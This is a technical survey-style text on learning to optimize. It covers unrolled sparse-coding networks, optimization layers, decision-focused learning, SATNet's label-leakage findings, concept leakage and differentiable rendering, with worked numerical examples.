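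With more parameters, a network can fit many more problems in this way. Fahy, Golbabaee and Ehrhardt (2024), in *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees*, consider a gradient step in which a trained matrix replaces the step size. They prove that one such matrix can solve up to n training problems with n unknowns in a single step, provided that the problems' initial gradients are linearly independent. For images of 10,000 pixels, a matrix could therefore fit 10,000 training images in one step and might still be useless on an image outside the training set.

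In *Learning to optimize*, Chen, Liu and Yin (2024) place learned methods between two extremes. Someone with only one problem should solve it once and store the result, while someone who faces every problem in a broad class should use the classical algorithm with the best worst-case guarantee. Training is worthwhile when many similar problems arise. Fahy and colleagues calculate the break-even number of problems by dividing the training time by the time saved per problem. If training takes ten hours and saves one second per problem, it breaks even after 36,000 problems.

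### Weights that allow convergence

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, asked which weights allow LISTA to converge at all. They gave each layer its own weights and defined convergence as approaching the true signal as the number of layers grows. This had to hold for every noiseless signal with at most s non-zero entries of limited size. They proved that, if W₂ stays bounded, any such network must satisfy two conditions in its deep layers:

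W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0

This is because a layer that receives the true x must return it unchanged. A threshold above zero would shrink x. Without a threshold, the layer returns W₁Ax + W₂x, which equals x for every sparse x only if W₂ = I − W₁A.

Chen and colleagues then imposed this coupling on every layer, which leaves one matrix and one threshold per layer to train. They proved that, if s is small enough, there are weights for which the error after k layers is at most

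sB × exp(−ck) + Cσ

where B limits the size of the entries, σ limits the noise, and c and C are positive constants that depend on A and s. Without noise, every layer reduces this bound by the same factor, which is called linear convergence. ISTA's general guarantee is only that the objective's excess over its minimum falls in proportion to 1/k. The coupling cost nothing in accuracy. In tests with 250 measurements, 500 unknowns and 16 layers, the coupled network ended as close to the true signals as the original LISTA, with about 2 million trained numbers instead of 6 million.

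However, the proof shows only that good weights exist, not that training finds them. Song, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, found that trained networks often violated conditions used in the proof, such as the requirement that every intermediate estimate have the same signs as the solution. When all layers shared one matrix, most violations were in the early layers. The conditions are sufficient but not all necessary, so these networks may still converge, but the proof does not guarantee that they do so at the 2018 rate.

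One response is to train fewer parameters. *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates the matrix W from A alone and trains only a step size and a threshold for each layer, or 32 numbers in a 16-layer network. It chooses W so that a non-zero unknown has little effect on the estimates of the other unknowns.

In the three-column example, the largest overlap is 0.8 if W = A and 5/7 (about 0.71) for the best possible W. With that W, a step size of 1, and thresholds that start at 5/7 and are multiplied by 5/7 at each layer, the two wrong entries never exceed the threshold, and the error in the third shrinks at the same rate as the thresholds. After ten layers the estimate is (0, 0, 0.97), whereas ten iterations of ISTA give (0.19, 0.28, 0.54). Because the thresholds approach zero, the third entry converges to its true value of 1 rather than 0.9.

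These thresholds assume that no entry is larger than 1. If the third entry is 3, the first layer returns (0.29, 0.79, 2.29), which contains two wrong entries. Liu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the entries are limited in size, and it requires noiseless measurements and fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, where μ is the smallest achievable overlap. For any matrix with 250 rows and 500 columns, μ is at least 0.045, so the theorem covers at most 11 non-zero entries, while the test signals of Chen and colleagues had about 50. The networks work well far outside the range of the proof, but the evidence for this is experimental.

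Liu and colleagues found that ALISTA performs about as well as LISTA, and they proved that, under their assumptions, no choice of weights is likely to make convergence faster than linear. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes a later version, HyperLISTA, with only three numbers to tune. But parameters that are best on average can be poor for an individual signal. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) therefore uses a small network with memory to choose the step sizes and thresholds for each signal as the algorithm runs. This method's advantage over others grew as the number of measurements fell.

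### A different target needs different weights

All these results concern the true signal, which is 1 in the example. Reaching the Lasso solution, 0.9, requires different weights. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, trained networks to minimize the Lasso objective. They proved that if a coupled network's weights converge and its output converges to the Lasso solution for all inputs, its deep layers must approach ordinary ISTA steps with a learned step size.

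ALISTA's matrix does not have this form, and ALISTA did not converge in their experiments. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) reports that it converges exponentially if training compares its output with known signals. The two findings are compatible, because a layer that leaves 1 unchanged cannot also leave 0.9 unchanged for the same measurements. A convergence guarantee for an unrolled network therefore means little unless we know what the network converges to.

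Ablin and colleagues' own network learns only the step sizes. It performed best when the solutions were very sparse, because only a few columns of A matter when most of a solution's entries are zero. The curvature along those columns is lower than L, so longer steps are safe. LISTA did better when the solutions were less sparse.

### Checks and restrictions on each step

The same observation led Ablin and colleagues to an algorithm that tries the longer step and accepts the result if no new entry has become non-zero. Otherwise, it takes the ordinary ISTA step. In the example, only the third entry is non-zero after 46 iterations. The curvature along its column is 1 instead of 2, so the step size can double, and a single step lands exactly on 0.9. Every iteration is guaranteed to lower the objective unless the objective is already at its minimum. However, the algorithm has to calculate a new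 curvature for each set of non-zero entries, which takes a lot of computation in large problems.

Safeguarding applies this idea to learned updates in general. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2023) describes a safeguarded system as one that tests each layer's output for some form of descent while it runs, and replaces any output that fails with a step of the classical algorithm. With a suitable test, convergence depends only on the classical step being valid for the problem, not on the trained weights. On curvature 6, for example, a safeguard would reject the step of size 1, which multiplies the error by −5, and use a step of size 1/4 instead.

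The test takes time, and it can also reject steps that would have helped later. Suppose a problem has two unknowns, with curvatures 1 and 4, and both start at 1. The trained step of size 1 moves them to (0, −3), which raises the objective from 2.5 to 18, and the next step, of size 1/4, reaches the exact solution. A safeguard that accepts only steps that lower the objective would reject the first step and take the classical one. The estimate after two steps would then be (0.56, 0), and the trained method would lose its main advantage.

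A restriction can also be part of the update itself. Song and colleagues study Math-L2O, in which a network chooses a step size for each unknown and a scaled sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 2/β, where β is an upper bound on the curvature. Any step sizes in this range lower a smooth objective unless the gradient is already zero. The design therefore guarantees descent, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the minimum, because the step sizes could shrink towards zero too soon.

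This restriction also slows convergence. If β is 4, every step must be shorter than 1/2, so any two steps leave more than a quarter of the error on curvature 1, which the unrestricted network solved exactly. The limit β must be correct as well, because on curvature 6 a step just under 1/2 nearly doubles the error.

Song and colleagues also addressed the gap left by the existence proofs by proving that, for least-squares problems, training such a network converges if the network is wide enough and its initial weights make it behave like gradient descent. Training then improves on gradient descent's guarantee, and in their experiments the final objective was up to 50% better. However, the theorem covers only the problems in the training set, and the required width grows with the number of those problems.

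Fahy and colleagues train the algorithm one step at a time, choosing each step to lower the average objective as far as possible. They prove convergence on the training set without restricting the learned matrices. To extend the proof to a class of unseen problems, they need a penalty that pulls the parameters towards plain gradient descent. The stronger the penalty, the less the method can gain from training.

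### What the layers of a trained network do

An unrolled network has the same sequence of steps as the original algorithm, but each layer does not necessarily improve on the one before. Hadou and colleagues tested this on a ten-layer LISTA network trained on small photographs. Its final output was accurate, but nearly all the progress took place in two layers. Between them, neither the distance to the solution nor the Lasso objective changed much. The training loss depends only on the last layer's output, so it does not require the earlier layers to reduce either quantity.

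Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that the outputs of LISTA's layers gradually improve. They trained their networks in stages, but Hadou and colleagues saw little progress in the middle layers even with similar training. The experiments also used different data and starting points, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

To remedy this, Hadou and colleagues add training constraints that require each layer to reduce the average distance to the solution by at least 5%. The constrained network reached the same final accuracy, and its estimates improved steadily from layer to layer. When they exempted the first layer from the constraint, that layer moved the estimates away from the solution.

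The constraints also made the network more robust to noise. The researchers added noise to the input images and computed new exact solutions for comparison. The constrained network's error grew slowly with the noise, while standard LISTA's error was larger at every noise level and grew faster. Training standard LISTA with noise in its layers barely helped.

If the network is flexible enough and has enough training data, each layer satisfies its constraint on average, up to a small margin, with high probability. Hadou and colleagues prove that the estimates then keep returning to a region around the solution. The size of this region is the margin divided by the required improvement per layer, so if each layer must improve by 5%, the region is twenty times the size of the margin. A constrained network is also slower, because it cannot reach the solution in two layers and needs more.

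Running a network past its trained depth is also risky. On curvature 3.9, the trained steps of 1 and 1/4 leave 7% of the initial error, but if the cycle starts again, the third step raises this to 21%. According to *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024), learned optimizers often perform poorly when they run for more iterations than they were trained for. Training on longer runs could help, but it takes more memory and can make the gradients explode.

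### Bounds on average performance

Sucker and colleagues give up worst-case proofs and bound the average performance instead. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which concerns a probability distribution over parameter settings rather than a single setting. In simplified form, their result is

average loss on new problems ≤ average loss on the training problems + remainder

The guarantee holds with a chosen high probability over the draw of the training problems, and the remainder shrinks as their number grows. It applies even to update rules too complicated for conventional analysis, as long as new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. The method can also restrict the distribution over parameters to settings that preserve properties such as convergence, so the user can decide how much speed to give up for reliability. In the four experiments, the learned algorithms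 were clearly faster than standard ones.

*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) applies guarantees of this type to LISTA and ALISTA and calibrates the guarantees with 20,000 random draws of the weights.

An average can hide rare failures. Suppose one problem in 10,000 had curvature 6 and the rest had curvatures 1 and 4. With a starting error of 1, the average squared error after the two trained steps would be only 0.0006. A bound on this average could be correct and reassuring even though the method diverges on the problem with curvature 6.

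### Instability in medical images

In medical imaging, a rare failure can matter more than average performance. Taking fewer measurements makes scans faster, and trained networks, many of them unrolled algorithms, can reconstruct sharp images from the reduced data. In 2020 Vegard Antun and colleagues tested several such networks for magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography, including one that unrolls gradient descent. They searched for the small input changes that would do the most damage, and found some that were almost invisible in the original image but caused severe artefacts in the reconstruction. Small details added to the original image, comparable to a tumour, could disappear from the reconstruction. Some networks also produced worse images when given more measurements.

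Later studies questioned whether this weakness is specific to trained networks. Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März compared networks with total-variation minimization, a classical method with proven robustness, and found that standard networks also withstood worst-case changes. In 2021 Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel found that classical sparsity-based methods were vulnerable to such changes too. Methods with and without trained networks also lost similar amounts of accuracy when tuned on one set of scans and tested on another.

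Some sensitivity is unavoidable in an accurate method. If two different images produce almost the same measurements, a method can reconstruct both correctly only if its output changes greatly with a tiny change in the data. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the instability comes from the missing measurements and how much from the training.

Sucker and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Moeller and colleagues in which a purely learned method failed to reconstruct crucial details of a medical image. Moeller and colleagues restricted their own network's output to directions that lower a hand-written objective, which let them prove convergence. The proof ensures that the network minimises this objective, but if the image at the minimum is missing a tumour, the network's final image will be missing it too.

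## Optimization solvers and planners as network layers

An optimization layer, unlike an unrolled algorithm, runs a solver until it converges and outputs the solution. The rest of the network supplies the numbers that define the problem, such as costs or limits. In a network that manages investments, for instance, earlier layers could output the fraction of the fund to put in each asset, and the optimization layer would return the closest fractions that sum to one and satisfy the fund's rules.

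### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The simplest useful case takes a number x and returns the closest number y that is at least 0. The layer minimizes ½(y − x)² subject to y ≥ 0. At the solution, the following conditions hold for some multiplier m, which measures how hard the constraint has to push:

y − x − m = 0

m × y = 0

y ≥ 0 and m ≥ 0

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For x = 2 the solution is y = 2 with m = 0, so the constraint is slack. For x = −3 the solution is y = 0 with m = 3, so the constraint binds.

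Implicit differentiation needs only the two equations. If x changes by dx, then

dy − dx − dm = 0

m × dy + y × dm = 0

At x = 2 the second equation becomes 2 × dm = 0, so dy = dx and the derivative is 1. At x = −3 it becomes 3 × dy = 0, so the derivative is 0. At x = 0 both m and y are zero, the second equation reduces to 0 = 0, and the derivative is undetermined. (This layer computes max(0, x), a standard component of neural networks.)

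Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, applied the same method to quadratic programs:

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Earlier layers can compute any of the matrices and vectors in this problem, or training can adjust them directly. If the objective curves upwards in every direction and no equality constraint is redundant, the solution has a unique derivative for almost all values of the data. The derivative comes from a system of linear equations whose matrix the solver has already factorized, so computing it takes almost no extra time. Most of the time goes to the solver, whose running time grows with the cube of the problem's size. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 dimensions.

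### Faster gradients and hard constraints

In 2019 Akshay Agrawal and colleagues extended optimization layers to general convex problems. Most work since then has tried to obtain the gradients with less computation, often by using the fact that slack constraints don't affect the derivative while binding ones act like equations.

*A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid the large KKT system. It holds the binding constraints fixed as equations, adds a small multiple of the training loss to the layer's objective, and measures how the solution moves. Suppose x = 2 in the example above and the training loss is (y − 5)², so the true gradient is −6. Minimizing ½(y − 2)² + 0.01 × (y − 5)² moves the solution from 2 to 2.0588. Dividing the change by 0.01 and reversing its sign gives −5.88. The error shrinks in proportion to the added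 multiple. The method works with any solver, but it relies on identifying the binding constraints correctly.

Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026) point out in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* that methods based on the KKT conditions usually assume away cases like x = 0, where the derivative is undetermined, although they easily occur in practice. For layers that project a point onto a set defined by linear constraints, they treat every constraint that holds with equality as binding, which gives a derivative of 0 at x = 0. They proved that this choice is consistent with the chain rule in a generalized sense, and that training with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, converges with these gradients.

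When a constraint is curved, the layer's derivative can depend on the curvature. Suppose a layer returns the closest point in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, so it maps the input (2, 0) to (1, 0). If the input moves sideways by a small amount, the output moves along the circle by half that amount. A method that replaced the circle with its tangent line would get the full amount, twice the correct derivative. *dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the curvature and obtains the derivative from one linear system, again with any solver.

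### What the constraints guarantee

After training, the layer's output still satisfies the constraints as written, up to the solver's tolerance. This is guaranteed by construction, provided the problem has a solution and the solver finds it. Alternatives that need less computation enforce the constraints less reliably. A penalty in the training loss only discourages violations, and Yang, Gu and Yuan report that unrolled or penalty-based approximations of a projection usually satisfy the constraints poorly.

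The output is also optimal for the inputs the layer received, and for convex problems one can check this without trusting the solver. Tao, Tong and Tan (2026) recommend duality theory for this check in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*. Suppose a layer splits traffic between two routes that cost 1 and 2 per car. No split can have an average cost below 1, because both routes cost at least 1. A split with an average cost of exactly 1 is therefore optimal, however the solver found it.

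The guarantee no longer holds if the network can create a problem without a solution. If it sets minimum shares of 0.6 and 0.5 for two assets whose shares must sum to one, the layer has nothing to return. Some newer layers handle infeasible problems, but a designer can also rule them out. Amos and Kolter generated test problems by choosing a point z₀ and a positive margin s₀ and then setting h = Gz₀ + s₀, so z₀ always satisfied the inequalities. A trainable layer can set its limits in the same way.

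A problem's solution can also be extremely sensitive to its data. The equations y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁ + 1.001y₂ = b have exactly one solution, but increasing b by 0.001 raises y₂ by 1. The derivative of y₂ with respect to b is 1,000, and a gradient step based on it may be far too large.

The opposite problem, a gradient of zero, is more common. Yang, Gu and Yuan use the example of two numbers that must sum to 1, the first of which must be at least 0.3. If these are portfolio shares and the network outputs (0.2, 1.0), the layer returns (0.3, 0.7). Small changes to the network's output don't change this result, so the network gets no training signal even if the best shares are (0.6, 0.4).

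In a linear program, where both the objective and the constraints are linear, this happens almost everywhere, as it does for the choice of roads in a shortest-path search. A common remedy adds a small quadratic term. For the two traffic routes this is (ε/2) × (z₁² + z₂²), where z₁ and z₂ are the shares of traffic. The share on the first route is then

z₁ = ½ + (c₂ − c₁)/(2ε), limited to the range from 0 to 1

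where c₁ and c₂ are the costs, here 1 and 2. At ε = 2 the first route gets 75% of the traffic and the gradient is usable. At ε = 0.5 it gets everything and the gradient is zero again. So ε plays the role of a temperature, and removing the quadratic term after training opens a discretization gap.

### Constraints learned from data

Training can also adjust the constraints. Amos and Kolter tested this on a small version of Sudoku, in which each row, column and 2-by-2 block of a 4-by-4 grid must contain the numbers 1 to 4. They trained an optimization layer on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without giving it the rules. The layer learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted.

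Here the output is guaranteed to satisfy only the learned constraints, and testing is needed to show whether these are the rules of Sudoku. The constraints are difficult to read from the trained matrix because its entries are not uniquely determined. Amos and Kolter note that multiplying a row and its right-hand side by the same number leaves the solution unchanged.

They also compared learned and engineered structure directly by removing noise from signals with flat stretches and occasional jumps. The classical method, total-variation denoising, penalizes differences between neighbouring values. An optimization layer can start from this penalty or learn one starting from random values.

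| Method | Error on training signals | Error on new signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 18.5 | 29.8 |
| Optimization layer, random start | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Total variation | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| Optimization layer, total-variation start | 13.8 | 14.4 |

From a random start, the layer learned a matrix much like the classical one, with pairs of neighbouring entries of opposite sign, but this approach was by far the least accurate. Starting from the engineered penalty and adjusting it gave the best result.

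### Costs that are not forecasts

The numbers that enter the solver may not represent the quantities they are named after, even if an engineer writes the constraints and they hold exactly. Many companies forecast quantities such as costs or demand, then use the forecast to optimize a plan. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecasting model on the quality of the plan. A common loss is regret, the true cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best one.

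Suppose two routes have true costs of 1 and 2.

| Predicted costs | Chosen route | Squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | first | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 20) | first | 405 | 0 |
| (1.6, 1.5) | second | 0.61 | 1 |

The second prediction leads to the right decision despite being useless as a forecast, while the third is close to the truth but leads to the wrong one. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) states that better predictions do not necessarily give better decisions. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) observe in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank* that the predicted costs only have to rank the possible solutions correctly. They therefore train on rankings of stored solutions, which reduces the number of times the solver has to run. Regret alone can't determine the scale of the costs, because multiplying all of them by ten changes no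 decision.

Sometimes the training loss favours a biased prediction. *Decision-Oriented Learning for Future Power System Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of electricity demand, where underestimating costs more than overestimating. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 units, each missing unit costs 3 and each surplus unit costs 1. Planning for the average, 100, costs 20 on average, while planning for 110 costs only 10. A model trained on this cost will output 110, which is a good plan, but anyone who used it to forecast sales would overestimate average demand by 10%.

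A solver may also depend on properties that real costs always have. *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (2024) trains a model to supply costs to an automated planner, which searches for the cheapest sequence of actions. Predicted costs can become negative, especially during training, and the planner then needs some correction. Adding a constant to every cost can change which plan is cheapest. If one plan has a single action that costs 3 and another has two actions that cost 1 each, the second is cheaper, but adding 2 to every cost makes the first cheaper, at 5 against 6. With negative costs corrected, the approach produced better plans than training the model to predict costs accurately.

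### A wrong model that suits the planner

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, trained a planner's whole model of the world in this way. Their simulated robots have a map and a goal but are unsure of their own position. One module, a Bayesian filter, maintains a belief b, which gives the probability of each position and changes with every movement and sensor reading. The other module is QMDP, a fast approximate planner. It computes the long-term value Q of each action a at each position s by repeating

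Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × sum over next positions s′ of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

V(s) = maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions

where R is the reward, T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. It then chooses the action with the highest value averaged over the belief. QMDP is short-sighted because its values assume that the robot will know its position from the next step on. It therefore sees no benefit in moving somewhere just to find out where it is.

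Every step has a usable gradient, so training can adjust the transition probabilities, the rewards and the sensor model. Karkus and colleagues trained the network to imitate QMDP run with the correct model, using only the runs that reached the goal. The table shows each system's success rate in new tests.

| Task | QMDP with the correct model | QMDP-net | Network without a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
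| Large grid | 97.6% | 98.6% | 19.4% |
| Maze | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

QMDP-net uses the same planning algorithm as its teacher, QMDP, but does far better in the maze and in Hallway2, a task designed to expose QMDP's weakness. Karkus and colleagues conclude that it learns "'incorrect', but useful" models that make up for the planner's limitations. For example, a false reward for visiting a distinctive corner could lead the robot to a place it recognizes. Selecting successful runs for training also mattered, since QMDP-net no longer outperformed QMDP when the data included failures.

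This compensation has a clear benefit, but it removed some of the model's engineered properties. The filter and the planner each have a copy of the transition probabilities, which should match because both describe the same robot. Forcing them to be equal sometimes made the robot perform worse, so neither copy can be read as a description of how the robot moves. The planner also adapts to the number of planning steps used in training. With a correct model, more steps give better value estimates. On a map of a building at MIT, a network trained with 90 steps succeeded in 86.2% of tests with 90 steps and 96.0% with 180, but only 91.4% with 450.

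### Visual Sudoku and the leaked labels

QMDP-net was given its map and learned a model from actions. SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and three colleagues introduced in 2019, was designed for a harder task. It is a differentiable layer for maximum satisfiability, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. The layer solves a smooth relaxation of this problem, and training adjusts the clauses. After training on 9,000 solved Sudoku puzzles, it solved 98.3% of new ones. In a visual version, a convolutional network first read the given digits from handwritten images, and the combined system solved 63.2%. It appeared to have learned, without labels for the images, to read digits and reason about them together.

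Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training labels showed SATNet which digit each image contained. The loss compared the whole completed grid with the solution, including the cells that were already filled in. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so their part of the loss trained the digit reader directly. In the runs that worked, the network learned to classify digits before it learned to solve puzzles. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, the system solved no puzzles. Ordinary Sudoku was unaffected because its given digits are already correct and add nothing to the loss.

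Even with the leaked labels, eight of their ten runs failed completely. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced the failures to an error in the gradient code and to where the labels entered the network. They corrected both and then found a way to train without the leaked labels.

| Visual Sudoku experiment | Labels for the given digits | New puzzles solved |
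|---|---|---|
| Original report | leaked | 63.2% |
| Chang and colleagues, average of ten runs | leaked | 11.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | removed | 0% |
| Topan and colleagues, corrected code | leaked | 66.5% |
| Topan and colleagues, corrected code | removed | 0% |
| Topan and colleagues, images grouped first | removed | 64.8% |

Their method first sorts the images into nine groups by appearance, without labels, and trains the digit reader to recognize the groups. It doesn't yet know which digit each group represents, but the rules of Sudoku treat all nine digits alike, so SATNet can begin to learn the rules with arbitrary group names. Comparing SATNet's answers with the labels of the empty cells then shows which group is which digit. The groups have to be at least about 88% correct for this to work, and four out of ten attempts at grouping fell short.

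A gradient through every module was therefore not enough to give the symbols their meaning. Chang and colleagues suggest testing any new differentiable solver on a much easier task, learning to map images of single digits to ten output variables. Some SATNet configurations did no better than chance on this task, while carefully chosen ones reached 99% accuracy.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

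SATNet failed visibly without labels, but a system with the correct rules built in can succeed at its task while misidentifying every symbol. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system predicts labels accurately and in accordance with the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly. This can happen even if the rules are complete and the data contain no errors.

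Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed module adds them. The training data contain only two kinds of sum, 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and no labels for individual digits. The intended reading gives the right totals, but so do others:

| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total for 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
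| Total for 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total for 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The addition is always correct, and the error appears only with a new combination of digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training loss, so better optimization would not remove them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of two natural remedies. The first is to require that the network can redraw each image from its reading. In the example, this would exclude shortcut A, which reads both 2 and 4 as 3, but not shortcut B, which keeps all three digits distinct. The second is to label some of the concepts. A label for the 4 would be enough, because the two totals then determine the 1 and the 2. Adding the sum 1 + 2 = 3 to the training data would also work. Digits that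 share no sum with a labelled one would remain ambiguous, so the number of labels needed depends on the rules and on which combinations occur in the data.

### Whether leakage does harm

A reasoning shortcut gives a symbol the wrong meaning, whereas leakage can add information to a symbol that has the right one, as in the concept bottleneck models that encode a label in the decimals of a concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes a possible medical case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so joint training may encode signs of spread in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the encoded information about spread.

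Leakage depends partly on the training loss, which in joint training is the task loss plus a weighted concept error. The same paper tested a model with two concepts and a label that was 1 if either concept was 1. With a weight of 0.01, the model's values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept itself. Other causes include an incomplete set of concepts and a label predictor too simple for the true relationship.

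*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a 2026 paper by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that some leakage is necessary because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the first model. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the additional values supply the information about the label that the concepts lack, and if the information that belongs to a concept stays in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept.

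To encourage this, the 73.3% model was trained with an extra loss term, the error in the label when all the concepts have their true values. The model then used its concepts much as the model without leakage did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

The argument is persuasive about accuracy but less persuasive about correcting the model. In October 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored a reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely. This happens because the additional values can learn to compensate for errors in the predicted concepts. Suppose the label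 is a sum, the model puts a concept at 0.8 instead of 1, and the additional values have learned to contribute the missing 0.2. If a user corrects the concept to 1, the total is 0.2 too high.

The extra loss term covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, whereas real users would correct a few. Verghese and colleagues trained bird-recognition models with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders. With the extra term, correcting all the concepts helped on average, but 91.2% of the sequences had a stage where the predictions were worse than with no corrections. Adding another term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4%. It also made the worst stages 93% less harmful on average, and accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%.

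## Renderers run backwards to recover scenes from images

A renderer takes as input a description of the objects' shapes and materials, the lights and the camera. People can read and correct this description, much as they can the concepts in a bottleneck model. Inverse graphics, or inverse rendering, starts from photographs and looks for a description that reproduces them. With a differentiable renderer, a program can start with a rough guess, compare the rendered image with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjust the description by gradient descent. If each part of the recovered description is right, a designer can repaint the object or place it in a room with different lighting.

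A physically based renderer calculates the light that leaves each surface point towards the camera:

outgoing light = emitted light + sum over all incoming directions of (incoming light × reflectance)

The reflectance depends on the material. For a matte surface, its main parameter is the albedo, the fraction of light the surface reflects. Incoming light may have bounced off other surfaces first, so a path tracer follows many random light paths and averages the light they carry. Rasterization is much faster. It projects triangles onto the image, keeps the nearest one at each pixel and usually approximates the lighting.

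### The gradient at an edge

Suppose a surface with brightness 0.9 covers the left fraction p of a pixel, and a background with brightness 0.2 fills the rest. The pixel's brightness is 0.2 + 0.7p, so its derivative with respect to p is 0.7. A renderer instead picks sample points inside the pixel, finds the surface at each point and averages the brightness values. Each value is either 0.9 or 0.2, and a tiny movement of the edge changes none of them. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zero, however many samples the renderer takes.

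The correct derivative has two parts, as Zeng, Cai and Zhao explain in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025). The interior term covers changes in brightness within each surface, and automatic differentiation handles it well. The edge term is the difference in brightness across an edge times the speed at which the edge moves, summed over all edges. In the example, the edge term is (0.9 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.7, which is the whole derivative. Changing an albedo moves no edges, so the naive gradient is good enough for albedo. It fails for parameters that move an outline or a shadow, such as an object's shape or a lamp's position.

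*Soft Rasterizer* (2019) replaces hard coverage with a smooth weight. In a simplified version, a surface's weight at a pixel is σ(d/g), where σ is the sigmoid, d is the pixel's distance to the surface's edge (negative outside) and g is the temperature. At g = 1, a pixel two units outside the bright surface has brightness 0.28 instead of 0.2, and its derivative with respect to the edge's position is 0.07. At g = 0.1, the added brightness and the derivative both nearly vanish. The method also blends surfaces at different depths, so hidden triangles get a gradient too.

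This gradient is exact for the blurred image, but photographs don't have the halos that blurring produces. In one reconstruction project, Petersen and his co-authors used a style-transfer network to address this difference between rendered and real images.

Other rasterizers keep the image sharp. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) blends the colours of neighbouring pixels only where an outline passes between them, and the blend changes smoothly as the outline moves. But if the triangles are very small, the renderer often misses the one that contains the outline, so those pixels get no edge gradient. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024) leaves the image unchanged and computes gradients as if tiny edges ran between the pixels. This also works for depth maps, where blending a near and a far depth would create a surface that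 does not exist.

None of these rasterizers follows light as it bounces around the scene. In *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018) followed the light and estimated the edge term directly. They pick random points on the edges, compare the light on the two sides and add the result to the interior term. According to Zeng and colleagues, this was the first unbiased derivative of the rendering equation, so the average of many estimates is correct even for shadows and reflections. Computing one gradient took seconds to minutes. Which edges form an outline depends on the viewpoint, and every bounce of light creates a new viewpoint, so the method has to search for edges again at each bounce.

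Path-space methods avoid this search. They pick an edge first, draw a line that grazes it, and extend the line in both directions until it reaches a light and the camera. Reparameterization methods change the variables of the integral instead of looking for edges. The first, from 2019, was approximate, and a 2020 refinement made it unbiased. A third option, from *A Simple Approach to Differentiable Rendering of SDFs* (2024), widens each edge to a thin band that random samples can hit. It uses the band only to compute the gradient and still renders the image from sharp surfaces.

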